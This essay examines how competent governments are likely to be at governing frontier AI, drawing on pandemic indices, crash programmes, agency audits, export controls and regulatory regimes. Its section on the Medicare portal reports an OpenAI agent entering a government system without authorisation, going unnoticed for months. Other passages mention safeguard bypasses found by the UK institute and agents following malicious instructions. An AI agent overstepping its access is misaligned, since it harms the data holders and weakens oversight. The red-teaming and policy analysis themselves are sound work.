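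A state needs little capacity to punish an opponent. Nixon only had to accept letters of resignation, Trump to post on social media, and the Pentagon to write a short memorandum, most of it after the event. Replacing what the opponent provided is harder. The military kept using Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after talks with Anthropic collapsed, and other parts of the government wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

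The fifth premise therefore doesn't depend on the first. A badly run government can be as dangerous to its critics as a competent one, perhaps more so, because it is less careful about whom it hurts and why. trevor allows for this when he imagines one official acting on poor judgement. But this possibility weakens his case for keeping quiet, which assumes a community can stay safe by not obstructing what the state values. Hegseth designated Anthropic a threat to national security after it had supplied the military for more than a year and agreed to nearly everything the Pentagon asked.

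## What past crises and state projects show about competence

The argument from competent states depends on how well governments will do something they have never done before. A forecaster can look at how they handled other new and urgent tasks, and whether anyone could have predicted the results. COVID-19 is a good test because governments' readiness for an epidemic had been scored just before it began. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries. The index used 140 questions about this one kind of emergency, whereas Hanson and Sigman measured state capacity in general.

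The United States ranked first, with 83.5 points out of 100, and Britain second, with 77.9. By mid-May 2020, Britain had the fourth-highest reported death rate among 36 mostly rich countries, and the United States the eighth-highest.

### The first studies of the index

Those 36 countries were members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked them on cases, deaths, tests and the share of patients who had recovered. The United States came 32nd, Britain 35th and the Netherlands last, although these three had the highest scores on the index. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41, so the countries that looked better prepared tended to do worse. Australia and South Korea were exceptions: both were in the index's top ten, and they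 came second and third on performance.

The performance ranking was crude. Luxembourg and Iceland had the most cases per million people, but they had also tested the most. New Zealand's recovery rate was 124%, and Norway's was 0.39%, even though about 97% of Norway's known patients had not died. These recovery rates mostly reflect how countries kept records.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that countries with higher index scores tended to have more Covid-19 deaths per million up to 1 July 2020, though the correlation was weak (0.31). After they adjusted for age and other national differences, the index score had no clear association with deaths. Each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10% higher.

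They also checked whether well-prepared countries found their first case sooner. Among the first 26 countries to report a case imported from China, importation risk estimated from air travel explained over 60% of the variation in timing when they excluded Nepal. The index explained very little of the remaining variation.

### Why the answer changed

Reported COVID-19 deaths are a poor way to compare governments. Countries with weak health systems miss many deaths, and countries with strong ones tend to have older populations, who are much more likely to die of the disease. Both problems make well-prepared countries look worse than they are.

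An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two countries have 10 million people each. People over 65 make up 20% of the first country's population and 5% of the second's. In a third country, used as the standard, the disease kills 1% of people over 65 and 0.05% of everyone else.

| | Older, well-prepared country | Younger, poorly prepared country |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 18,000 | 5,000 |
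| Actual deaths | 18,000 | 15,000 |
| Deaths expected from age alone | 24,000 | 9,750 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.75 | 1.54 |

Measured by reported deaths, the country with the older population did 3.6 times as badly as the other. Counting all deaths reduces the ratio to 1.2, and after adjusting for age, it did about twice as well.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, compared the index with estimated excess deaths in 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. Excess deaths are those above the number expected without a pandemic. To adjust for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number its age structure would predict. Before this adjustment, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11, which could easily be chance. Afterwards it was −0.39, meaning that better-prepared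 countries tended to have lower ratios. With national income held constant, each 5 extra points on the index went with a ratio 0.21 lower (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.37). A score 20 points higher would therefore go with a ratio 0.84 lower, a large difference given the world average of 1.79.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) later separated the effect of correcting for missing deaths from the effect of correcting for age. It estimated that rich countries had recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. In the first 300 days of each country's epidemic, a 10% higher index score was associated with a 3% higher reported death rate. Most of the reversal came from correcting for missing deaths, after which the same difference in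 score was associated with a 7% lower death rate. Correcting for age as well made the rate 10% lower.

The results also depended on when deaths were counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared Britain and the major countries of the European Union at several dates. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher preparedness scores had higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021. The virus had reached some well-prepared countries early, and the early studies ended before death rates in other countries had caught up.

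### How much the index really predicted

The newer result disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced their estimates of excess deaths with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. The estimates differ even for countries with good records. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, which comes from the same institute as Ledesma's figures, puts American excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 at 1.13 million, while *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* puts them at 932,000. Where records are missing, researchers have to model the deaths. If they inferred a country's missing deaths from its weak health system, they would partly build in the relationship that Ledesma's team was looking for.

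The team also had a stake in the answer, because it included staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index. Its main analysis used the 2021 edition, which is a poor test of whether the index could forecast deaths that began in 2020, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) adjusted for age and under-reporting in 177 countries and still found no meaningful relationship between preparedness and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Analysing these two outcomes separately may explain part of the disagreement with other studies. If a well-prepared country had 10% fewer infections and a 10% lower fatality rate, each difference might be too small to detect, but together they would mean 19% fewer deaths. Trust predicted infections better than preparedness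 did. If the relationship is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented about 40% of infections.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 countries through 2024. Higher index scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but in most years the relationship was not statistically significant within either the advanced or the emerging economies. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes any relationship harder to detect. Still, the index may mostly have measured whether a country was rich and well run.

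The 2023 results support the same conclusion. Among the index's items, general government effectiveness had one of the strongest correlations with deaths (−0.60). The scores for emergency response operations had almost no correlation with deaths (−0.03), and those for rehearsing response plans had little (−0.12).

This limits what a forecaster can learn from a country's rank. Even a correlation of −0.39 leaves about 85% of the variation unexplained, and the rank is mostly useful for telling rich countries from poor ones. Forecasts about frontier AI mainly concern a few powerful states. The United States had the highest score in the world, but after every correction it came only 41st of 57 high-income countries.

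### One government, two results

The United States scored 98.2 on the index for detecting and reporting epidemics early, the highest of any country, but its first COVID-19 test failed a few months later.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began developing its COVID-19 test in mid-January 2020. On 6 February, a final quality check suggested that the kit could fail 33% of the time, according to NPR's *CDC Report* (2020). The agency sent the kit out anyway, and within days many state and local laboratories could not get it to work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that the faulty part wasn't needed to detect the virus, but officials took weeks to remove it.

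The CDC later blamed the failure of its first COVID-19 test on contamination and a design flaw, according to BuzzFeed News' *The CDC Blames Contamination And Design Flaws*. Auditors were less sure of the cause, but HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) found that the agency had no established process for developing an emergency test and gave the lead laboratory minimal resources. That laboratory designed the kit and checked its quality. It had nine staff, only three of them full-time employees, according to *Secret Investigation Documents Reveal How The CDC's First COVID Test Failed*. Dark Daily (2024) reports that the laboratories used two incompatible document systems, so staff could not tell current procedures from drafts and obsolete versions.

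The agency had a working kit by late February, within two months of China publishing the virus's genome. That would be quick in ordinary times, but the country had no good substitute meanwhile. Other laboratories needed emergency authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration to use their own tests, and the regulator relaxed this rule only on 29 February. South Korea had authorised a private company's test on 4 February.

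In May the same government launched Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defence departments to speed up vaccines. Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2020). Regulators authorised the first two vaccines in December, seven months after the programme began. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how officials chose vaccines that worked in different ways, in case one approach failed. Companies overlapped stages of their trials and prepared for mass production before they had results.

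| | First test | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A small laboratory with a gap in oversight above it | A scientific head and an army general, backed by two departments |
| Money | Minimal at first | About $18 billion by autumn 2020 |
| Suppliers | One design, made by the agency | Six vaccines from private companies |
| Procurement | No set way to get extra staff or space | Advance purchases, flexible contracts and priority orders for supplies |
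| Goal | A working test | 300 million doses, with the first by January 2021 |

Having several suppliers probably helped most. If each of six vaccines had an independent 30% chance of arriving on time, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. A single test design would need an 88% chance of success to match that. The vaccines weren't fully independent, because most targeted the same protein, but they didn't all fail together. American regulators never authorised AstraZeneca's, and Sanofi's fell far behind after a weak trial result.

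Procurement rules mattered too. The government signed some of its largest vaccine deals as "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. It could also require suppliers to fill vaccine orders first.

The comparison doesn't prove that these differences caused the results. The vaccine team could build on technology that companies had worked on for years. It also started in May as a top priority with the president's full support, whereas the test team started in January, when few Americans were worried and the test was not a top priority. That contrast fits the theory that leaders' attention matters most.

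Warp Speed also struggled once it depended on thousands of local clinics. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020 but reached about 3 million.

### The Manhattan Project

People who expect governments to take over AI often compare it with the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves took charge of the project in September 1942 and soon had first claim on scarce materials. He tested a bomb less than three years later. By the end of 1945 the project had cost about $1.9 billion, or roughly $35 billion today, and at its peak it employed nearly 130,000 people.

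Most of the Manhattan Project's work was industrial. More than four-fifths of the money went to the sites that made enriched uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% to the laboratory at Los Alamos. Leslie Groves, who ran the project, paid for several production methods at the same time because nobody knew which would work. Private companies built and ran the factories, and the chemical company DuPont took a profit of one dollar.

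The US government hid the Manhattan Project from Americans much more effectively than from the Soviet Union. Most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. As a senator, Harry Truman dropped an inquiry into the spending at the secretary of war's request, and he learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. By then at least three people at Los Alamos (Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass) had passed secrets to Soviet agents.

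The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949, when the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely date. American officials had run an extraordinary research project but failed to protect it or to see how far their rival had got. A secret AI project could be even harder to protect, because the Soviets still had to build factories to make plutonium, while a thief who copied a finished model would not need to build the equivalent.

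### China's chip funds

China's long effort to make its own advanced chips is a more recent example, and its success is harder to judge. In 2014 the government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It raised about 139 billion yuan at first, then 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, just under $100 billion in total. That is about two and a half times what TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's best chips, spent on factories and equipment in 2025.

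Chinese officials wanted the country to make 70% of the chips it used by 2025. The research firm IC Insights put the share at about 17% in 2021, including chips from foreign-owned factories, and expected it to reach 21% by 2026. Local officials in Wuhan backed a planned $20 billion factory that closed without selling any chips. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators began investigating Ding Wenwu, the head of the state chip investment fund known as the Big Fund, and several of the fund's executives.

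The money also produced real companies. SMIC, a chipmaker the fund supports, made an advanced processor for a Huawei phone in 2023 despite American export controls on the best equipment. Two other state-backed companies, YMTC and CXMT, became serious competitors in memory chips.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the kind of machine that prints the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. The prototype had not yet made a working chip, and the government was aiming for 2028. People familiar with the project called it China's Manhattan Project. But Tencent and Alibaba were still among the buyers approved for American AI chips in 2026, twelve years after the first fund.

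A government can waste a lot of money and still get much of what it wants if it keeps spending and knows what it is trying to copy. Forecasters needed to consider both China's corruption cases and its budgets, because the corruption cases alone would have led them to underestimate China and the budgets alone would have led them to expect it to catch up years ago.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

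Groves could hire many of the best physicists for the Manhattan Project because they had few other uses for their skills in wartime and many feared a German bomb. AI researchers have better alternatives, and some would quit rather than work for the military. A government that bought their companies could therefore lose the people who make those companies valuable.

A government AI project would not need to supply the money. Four technology companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, which is more than 2% of US GDP, while the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year. A government project would add something only if it provided what companies can't easily buy, such as faster permits for power stations or protection from foreign spies.

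A national AGI project would also have a less clear goal than the Manhattan Project, which had to produce a bomb that exploded, or Operation Warp Speed, which had to produce doses of a vaccine that worked in trials. There is no agreed test for AGI, so officials could not easily tell whether the project was close to success or which laboratory deserved more money. A lagging government trying to match a rival's existing model would have a much clearer goal, so its project would be more like China's effort to catch up in chips.

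Operation Warp Speed is a better model for most of what Washington might do to speed up AI, since it left the research to private companies and removed obstacles. It is a poor guide to a slowdown, because the vaccine companies wanted to do what the government was paying them for, whereas an AI company told to stop training a model would lose money by obeying.

### The projects nobody remembers

People who call for "a Manhattan Project for AI" have chosen an example they know succeeded. They rarely mention the nuclear-powered bomber, on which the United States spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961. President Kennedy cancelled it before any aircraft had flown on nuclear power. Japan's Fifth Generation project is a closer match for AI. From 1982, the government spent about $400 million over a decade on computers meant to reason, and industry found little use for the results. Fear of that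 project helped persuade the American government to fund the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA also abandoned.

Selective memory can badly distort an estimate. If governments had launched 40 crash programmes and 10 had succeeded, the true success rate would be 25%. But if people still talked about 8 of the successes and only 6 of the failures, a well-read forecaster would know of 14 programmes and conclude that 57% succeed.

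A better method is to choose the group of cases before looking at the results, for example every American research programme since 1940 that had a presidential order and a budget above a set amount. This would still miss programmes that remain secret. It also wouldn't settle which group AI belongs to, and careful forecasters who disagree about that could get very different answers.

### What to infer about the five tasks

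A warning can arrive long before a serious response. Albert Einstein's letter about atomic bombs reached President Roosevelt in October 1939. The government's first grant for uranium research was $6,000, and Leslie Groves took over the Manhattan Project almost three years after the letter arrived. In 2020, Operation Warp Speed began four months after the first American COVID-19 case. A forecaster should therefore estimate this delay separately from when officials first hear about a danger from AI.

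Both successful American projects had leaders with the president's backing and the authority to settle disputes. Someone predicting a fast, coherent AI programme should look for the appointment of a leader with similar backing and authority, rather than the head of a task force whose job is to write a report.

The evidence for competence is strongest in mobilising resources. When the goal is easy to measure and companies are willing, the American government can commit billions of dollars within months, even while another of its agencies is failing at something much cheaper. It has less control over whether the right people will work for it.

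These projects show little about how well a government can enforce rules on others, because the government mostly paid companies to do what it wanted. The closest evidence comes from pandemic rules, where public trust seemed to matter more than preparedness. Trust may matter less for frontier AI, since a handful of companies are much easier to watch than a whole population.

**Self-restraint.** By late 1944 Allied investigators had found good evidence that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because the reason for the project had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. Few members of Congress knew the project existed, so few could object. A government that started a secret AI project out of fear of China could likewise keep it going after learning that China was far behind.

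## What AI policy has shown about competence so far

Governments are most attentive during crises and crash programmes, but most AI policy is routine. Agencies have to write plans, hire specialists, check shipments and follow up complaints, usually without a president's attention. The implementation gap is the difference between what a law or order requires and what agencies do, and researchers have tried to measure it in the United States.

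### Counting what agencies did

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined three American measures with the force of law: a 2019 order on AI leadership, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They split the texts into 45 requirements, such as a report due by a certain date. In October and November 2022 they searched for public evidence that each one had been met. Where a requirement was vague, they gave the agencies the benefit of the doubt.

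They could verify 27% of the requirements as implemented. Agencies had failed to meet seven requirements, or 16%, by the deadline. They could not determine the status of the other 26, or 58%. Their abstract uses the looser phrase "fewer than 40 percent", which later work such as *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) repeats.

If agencies had quietly done all of those 26, the true rate would be about 84%, and if they had done none, it would be 27%. The study therefore doesn't prove that agencies ignored most of what the law required.

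The evidence is stronger where the requirement was to publish something, because an agency that published nothing had not complied. Only 5 of 41 agencies posted a plan for regulating AI. The Department of Energy's plan had "None" in every section, while the health department's listed 11 relevant statutes and four planned regulations. Agencies also had to publish inventories of their own AI systems. Of 49 agencies already known to use machine learning, 23 had not published one. Customs and Border Protection left out a facial recognition system that had its own public website, so secrecy is an unlikely reason for the omission.

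Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of expertise and committed leaders, made worse by unclear instructions. The orders did not specify which agencies had to comply, and the researchers got no answer when they asked a member of the responsible committee. They also consider whether agencies lacked the will to comply, since Trump signed the second order in December 2020, weeks before leaving office, and agencies may have expected it not to last.

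Lack of attention seems to have been a large part of the problem. After the findings came out in December 2022, eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation. Agencies that could do this soon after bad publicity could probably have done it by the original deadline.

### What later audits found

Later results were much better. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* that by October 2024, 30 of 35 large agencies (86%) had published the plans required under President Biden's AI order. They contrast this with the 12% that had published plans under the 2019 order. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the plans were different and the earlier group included smaller regulators.

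GAO, the congressional auditor, checked 13 requirements that were due in March 2024 and found all of them "fully implemented". Outside researchers had more trouble confirming claims of implementation. GAO can ask agencies for internal documents, while the outside researchers searched agency websites, so some of the apparent improvement may come from GAO's better access.

Publishing a plan is also a fairly low bar. Wang and colleagues read the plans of the 42 agencies that had filed one:

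| What the plan contained | Agencies |
|---|---|
| An internal body to govern AI | 37 (88%) |
| Work on guidance for generative AI | 25 (60%) |
| Specific safeguards and oversight for it | 14 (33%) |
| Details of how the safeguards operate | 9 (21%) |

Most agencies had set up a committee, but far fewer could explain what would happen if an employee put confidential records into a chatbot. Of the publicly named chief AI officers, 89% already had another senior job. About two-thirds of agencies asked Congress for no AI money. Excluding the Pentagon's $435 million, those that did ask requested an average of $270,000 for the chief AI officer's work, enough to pay for one or two specialists.

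Safeguards are even rarer in the funding agencies award to others. Only nine of 407 AI-related federal funding opportunities contained explicit guardrails, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya*. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a paper on federal grants, notes that a 2022 law on AI training does not explicitly cover grant specialists.

Some rules for civilian agencies survived Trump's revocation of Biden's order. According to the Atlantic Council, the current White House memoranda tell agencies to adopt AI faster and buy it more easily. They also require risk management for high-impact systems and, for generative AI, documentation and unbiased outputs. An agency with one part-time AI official now has to adopt AI faster while doing more checks.

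### How reasonable rules go wrong

Pahlka (2024), a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center think tank, explains how capable people following a sensible law can get a bad result through what she calls a "cascade of rigidity". Her main example is a federal information security law that offers about 300 controls for protecting software. A good team would choose the controls that suited its project and spend the rest of its time on testing.

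In practice, several layers of managers and compliance officers have to approve the software. Most of them can't judge which controls matter, and anyone who accepts a shorter list will look careless if something goes wrong. Teams therefore have to implement all 300 controls, which adds months or even years and takes time away from the testing that would have made the software secure.

Hiring is similar. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a contest to find security flaws in Pentagon software, and the contest's organisers encouraged him to apply for a job. His résumé listed the programming tools he had used, but the human resources officer did not recognise them as the "wide range of knowledge" in the job description and rejected him. When the organisers intervened, Cable was advised to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and try again. The hiring rules were meant to stop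 officials from favouring their friends, but Cable got the job only after increasingly senior officials stepped in for him.

Pahlka saw the same thing starting to happen with AI. One official told health researchers that certain programmes submitting data could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out basic mathematical analysis. She also worried that Biden's order would require the Postal Service to let people opt out of having a machine read their handwriting, as machines have done since the 1960s. Trump revoked the order before anyone could test that prediction.

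Her evidence is a set of memorable stories, and she doesn't show how often such things happen. Lawrence and colleagues want more precise mandates as the remedy, but she expects each layer of the bureaucracy to turn extra detail into another rigid requirement. Both could be partly right, because an order can state exactly which agencies it covers and still let them decide how to do the work.

They agree that government needs more experts. In 2020, by one estimate, about 60% of new machine-learning PhDs went into industry and less than 2% into government. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of federal pay at around $250,000, a fraction of what companies offer even a typical AI specialist. The institute campaigns for faster government adoption of AI, but the pay gap is real. Hiring rules are easier to fix than pay, and leaders can relax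 them when they care enough. For Biden's AI recruitment drive, the government let agencies bypass some of the usual procedures.

### Export controls and smuggled chips

Enforcing an export control is harder than writing an AI plan, because some people make money by breaking the control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for keeping restricted AI chips out of China. It has fewer than 600 employees, who also control exports of many other goods. Congress gave it about $191 million in 2024 and about $235 million for 2026. In 2025, BIS had one export control officer for Australia and all of Southeast Asia, which is one of the main smuggling routes.

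The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Prosecutors have since brought some large cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Workers had relabelled some of the chips with a fake brand name. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over a much larger alleged scheme to send servers to China through Southeast Asia.

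These cases are hard to turn into a measure of success. At roughly $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips, which is around 4% of the middle estimate for a year's smuggling but half of the lowest. The cases and the estimates also cover periods that only partly overlap. If outsiders can't say within a factor of ten how many chips get through, the government probably can't be very sure either.

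Export controls still have some effect despite smuggling, because smuggled chips cost more and are harder to maintain. But a slowdown treaty would need much better records of where chips are, and the United States struggles to track even the chips its own companies sell.

Weak political will makes limited enforcement capacity worse. On the day Trump agreed to H200 sales to China, the Justice Department announced the guilty pleas of smugglers who had been exporting the same chip. An officer deciding whether to spend a year on a smuggling case might reasonably wonder whether the chips would still be restricted when it ended.

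### Testing advanced models

Governments have done better at building small teams of technical experts. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 under an earlier name. The institute reports a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies and universities. Its American counterpart, CAISI, grew out of an institute that started with about $10 million from Congress in 2024.

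The two institutes jointly tested versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release in late 2024. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) notes that the British institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered research on more than 30 advanced systems. In every system it tested, the institute found a way to bypass the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. Finding one for biological misuse took its experts about 10 minutes with one model, but more than seven hours with another released six months later. A government that can measure such a change does not have to rely on companies' own claims about how safe their models are.

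CAISI did its more than 40 assessments with far less money. In 2025 it published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. The finding was useful, but it also suited an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI.

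These teams are good evidence that a government can notice what AI systems can do if it hires specialists and gives them one clear job. They are much weaker evidence that it can control those systems, because neither institute can force a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Within days of the June 2026 order, the White House also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. A government can quickly assemble a few dozen people with unusual skills, but it can also easily lose or silence them.

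### Europe's powers and delays

The European Union has chosen legal authority over voluntary testing. Its AI Act has applied to the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but nobody could fine them under it for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

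The AI Office had a little over 125 staff in 2025, and only some of them work on the most advanced models. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules. A few months is too short to judge enforcement, particularly since regulators usually start by requesting information. It would be more worrying if, by the end of 2027, the office had not evaluated any model that a company did not want it to see.

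The EU has already postponed the other half of the law, which sets duties for "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 and are now due in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Some of this delay came from a lack of capacity. The European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies were supposed to follow, and many member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the law. But companies and several governments had also lobbied for a delay because they thought the rules would hurt European competitiveness. The unfinished standards gave them a strong argument, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from inability and how much from doubts about the rules.

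### What China's filing system achieves

China requires companies to register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion before offering it to the public. A company applies through its provincial cyberspace office, which reviews the application before passing it to the national regulator. Under the technical standard issued in 2024, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

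The system gives the government leverage because a large company can't launch a chatbot for the Chinese public without going through it. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the national process. China has since added rules on labelling AI-generated content, on human-like chatbots and on agents, according to the World Internet Conference.

Most of the tests in China's registration system concern a model's answers, especially about politics. They provide little evidence about whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power station. The system also covers only services offered to the public, so a laboratory can train a model for internal use without registering it. Forecasters should therefore be careful about treating the system as proof that Beijing could enforce a limit on dangerous research.

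Enforcement is less consistent outside the big companies. An app that uses somebody else's registered model needs only local registration, and provinces decide how hard to look for apps that skip it. Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong handle many of the applications and get much more practice than those in poorer provinces. Shanghai has run its own campaign against unregistered services.

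China's national regulator sometimes makes up for patchy enforcement with a campaign. In the first phase of one in 2025, authorities dealt with more than 3,500 AI apps, agents and other products that broke the rules. This was about ten times the number of services then on the national register, although many were small programs that would never have belonged there. The campaign shows that China can act on a large scale when its leaders pay attention, and that routine enforcement had missed many violations.

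### An intruder in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not know until it was told in September.

The first possible failure is in detection. Security systems flag familiar signs of an attack, such as thousands of login attempts or known malware. An agent clicking through a website can look much like a person doing the same. The portal's logs may well have recorded the visit, but they are of little use until someone has a reason to read them.

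The second is in reporting. The three months include both the time the developer took to discover what its agent had done and the time before anybody told the government. Better monitoring inside AI companies would shorten the first delay, and a legal duty to report would shorten the second. Australian privacy law gives an organisation 30 days to assess a suspected breach of the data it holds, but the 30 days don't start for a government agency that hasn't noticed the breach.

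We can't tell from one incident how often governments miss such intrusions, but it does show a problem with counting them. Intrusions that no one reports are left out of the count, so the government most in need of help could have the fewest on record. For example, if a hypothetical government detects 20% of intrusions itself and hears about another 30% from companies, its records will contain half of what happened. If companies then stop reporting, the recorded number will fall by 60% with no improvement in security.

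### Do capable governments hide their failures?

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) suggests that something similar happens between countries. The title refers to imperial China, where ministers who controlled which documents reached the emperor could govern in his name. In a modern office, AI systems might select the evidence and draft the decision, leaving an official to approve it. Niu argues that a smooth digital administration could absorb its mistakes before the public hears of them.

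To test this, Niu compared two measures for ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The first was the United Nations score for the quality of each government's online services, which runs from 0 to 1. The second was whether the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on press reports, had any entry for the country in the following year. A score 0.1 higher was associated with a probability of an entry about 10 percentage points lower. With only ten countries, the 95% range runs from roughly 21 points lower to 1 point higher, so the result could be chance.

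A second version of the test gave a statistically significant result, but it covered only six countries because it had to exclude any that had incidents every year or not at all. Online services had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per person.

Niu calls the study a "plausibility probe" and accepts that capable governments may simply be safer. Outside observers cannot easily tell a government that prevents failures from one that conceals them. The United Nations publishes its scores only every two years, so the 80 yearly observations contain much less information than 80 independent ones would. The database also covers failures by private companies, such as self-driving car crashes, and it is hard to see how good online government services, such as tax filing, would stop newspapers from reporting them.

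Niu's examples are more persuasive than the regressions, up to a point. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system sent welfare recipients demands for money that many did not owe, and left them to prove the demands wrong. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Both countries had excellent digital services, and the harm went on for years in both.

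But newspapers were reporting Robodebt's false debts by early 2017, and the government kept the scheme going until late 2019. Officials could see the failure and did not want to act on it. The scheme also used simple arithmetic, averaging people's annual income, rather than AI. It supports the more modest point that a lack of reported failures is poor evidence of safety, and it shows that public reports of failure may not be enough to make a government stop.

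### Why readiness on paper is not performance

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI as of 31 August 2026. Its researchers looked for public evidence on 130 specific points, such as whether a country had a channel for reporting AI incidents. They combined these into 22 ratings per country. The table gives the share of ratings in the top two of five tiers, which the assessment treats as "relatively stable arrangements":

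| Area | Top two tiers | Least common arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 51% | Resources and ability to implement policy (7 of 24 countries) |
| Monitoring and response | 44% | Registers and audits of AI systems (6) |
| International cooperation | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification | 36% | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety | 34% | Control over how companies deploy AI (5) |
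| Accountability | 27% | Oversight of data, supply chains and open models (5) |

The 24 countries show a pattern similar to the one in the American agencies' plans. Governments find it easier to create an institution than to make it do difficult work. Sixteen of the countries had good arrangements for setting standards, but only six had them for reporting incidents.

The assessment is more careful than most because it does not count adopting a rule as implementing it. To get the top rating for its laws, a country needs a record of an actual decision about an AI product. But one decision is enough, so a regulator that fines a single company can score as well as one that inspects hundreds. The researchers also recorded "No" whenever they found no public evidence. Lawrence and colleagues had the same problem with their 26 unsettled requirements, and it favours governments that publish a lot.

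The assessment gives no overall score for any country, so its ratings are hard to check against events. It also leaves out military AI, and its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, companies that any serious Chinese regulation would have to restrain. These limitations don't make the broad pattern wrong, but using the figures to predict how a particular government will behave would be a mistake.

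The Medicare case shows the difficulty. Australia was one of the 24 countries, and the agent got into the portal during the period the assessment covered. The government heard about it only after the period had closed, so even a perfect search of the public record on 31 August would have found no trace of it.

The pandemic index had the same weakness, since its emergency response scores barely correlated with deaths. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, also warns against mistaking indicators for a full picture of how well a government performs.

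Unannounced drills would be a better measure. A government could hire a team to send a harmless agent into one of its own websites, then record how many days it took somebody to notice, tell the right office and shut it out. It could repeat the drill each year and compare agencies. Few governments would volunteer to publish the results, probably because the first ones would be embarrassing.

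## How the choice of governance strategy depends on the capacity assumed

Anyone who recommends a strategy for governing frontier AI is also guessing how well governments will carry it out. The guess matters because different strategies require different state capacities. For example, a government needs foreign intelligence to find the AI projects it plans to sabotage abroad, but not to run a licensing agency.

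This table gives a rough judgement of which of the five tasks each strategy depends on most:

| Strategy | Tasks it depends on most | What happens if the state is bad at them |
|---|---|---|
| International halt | Noticing, enforcing, restraining itself | Honest states stop and others carry on in secret |
| Domestic licensing | Noticing, deciding, enforcing | Officials approve everything or hold everything up |
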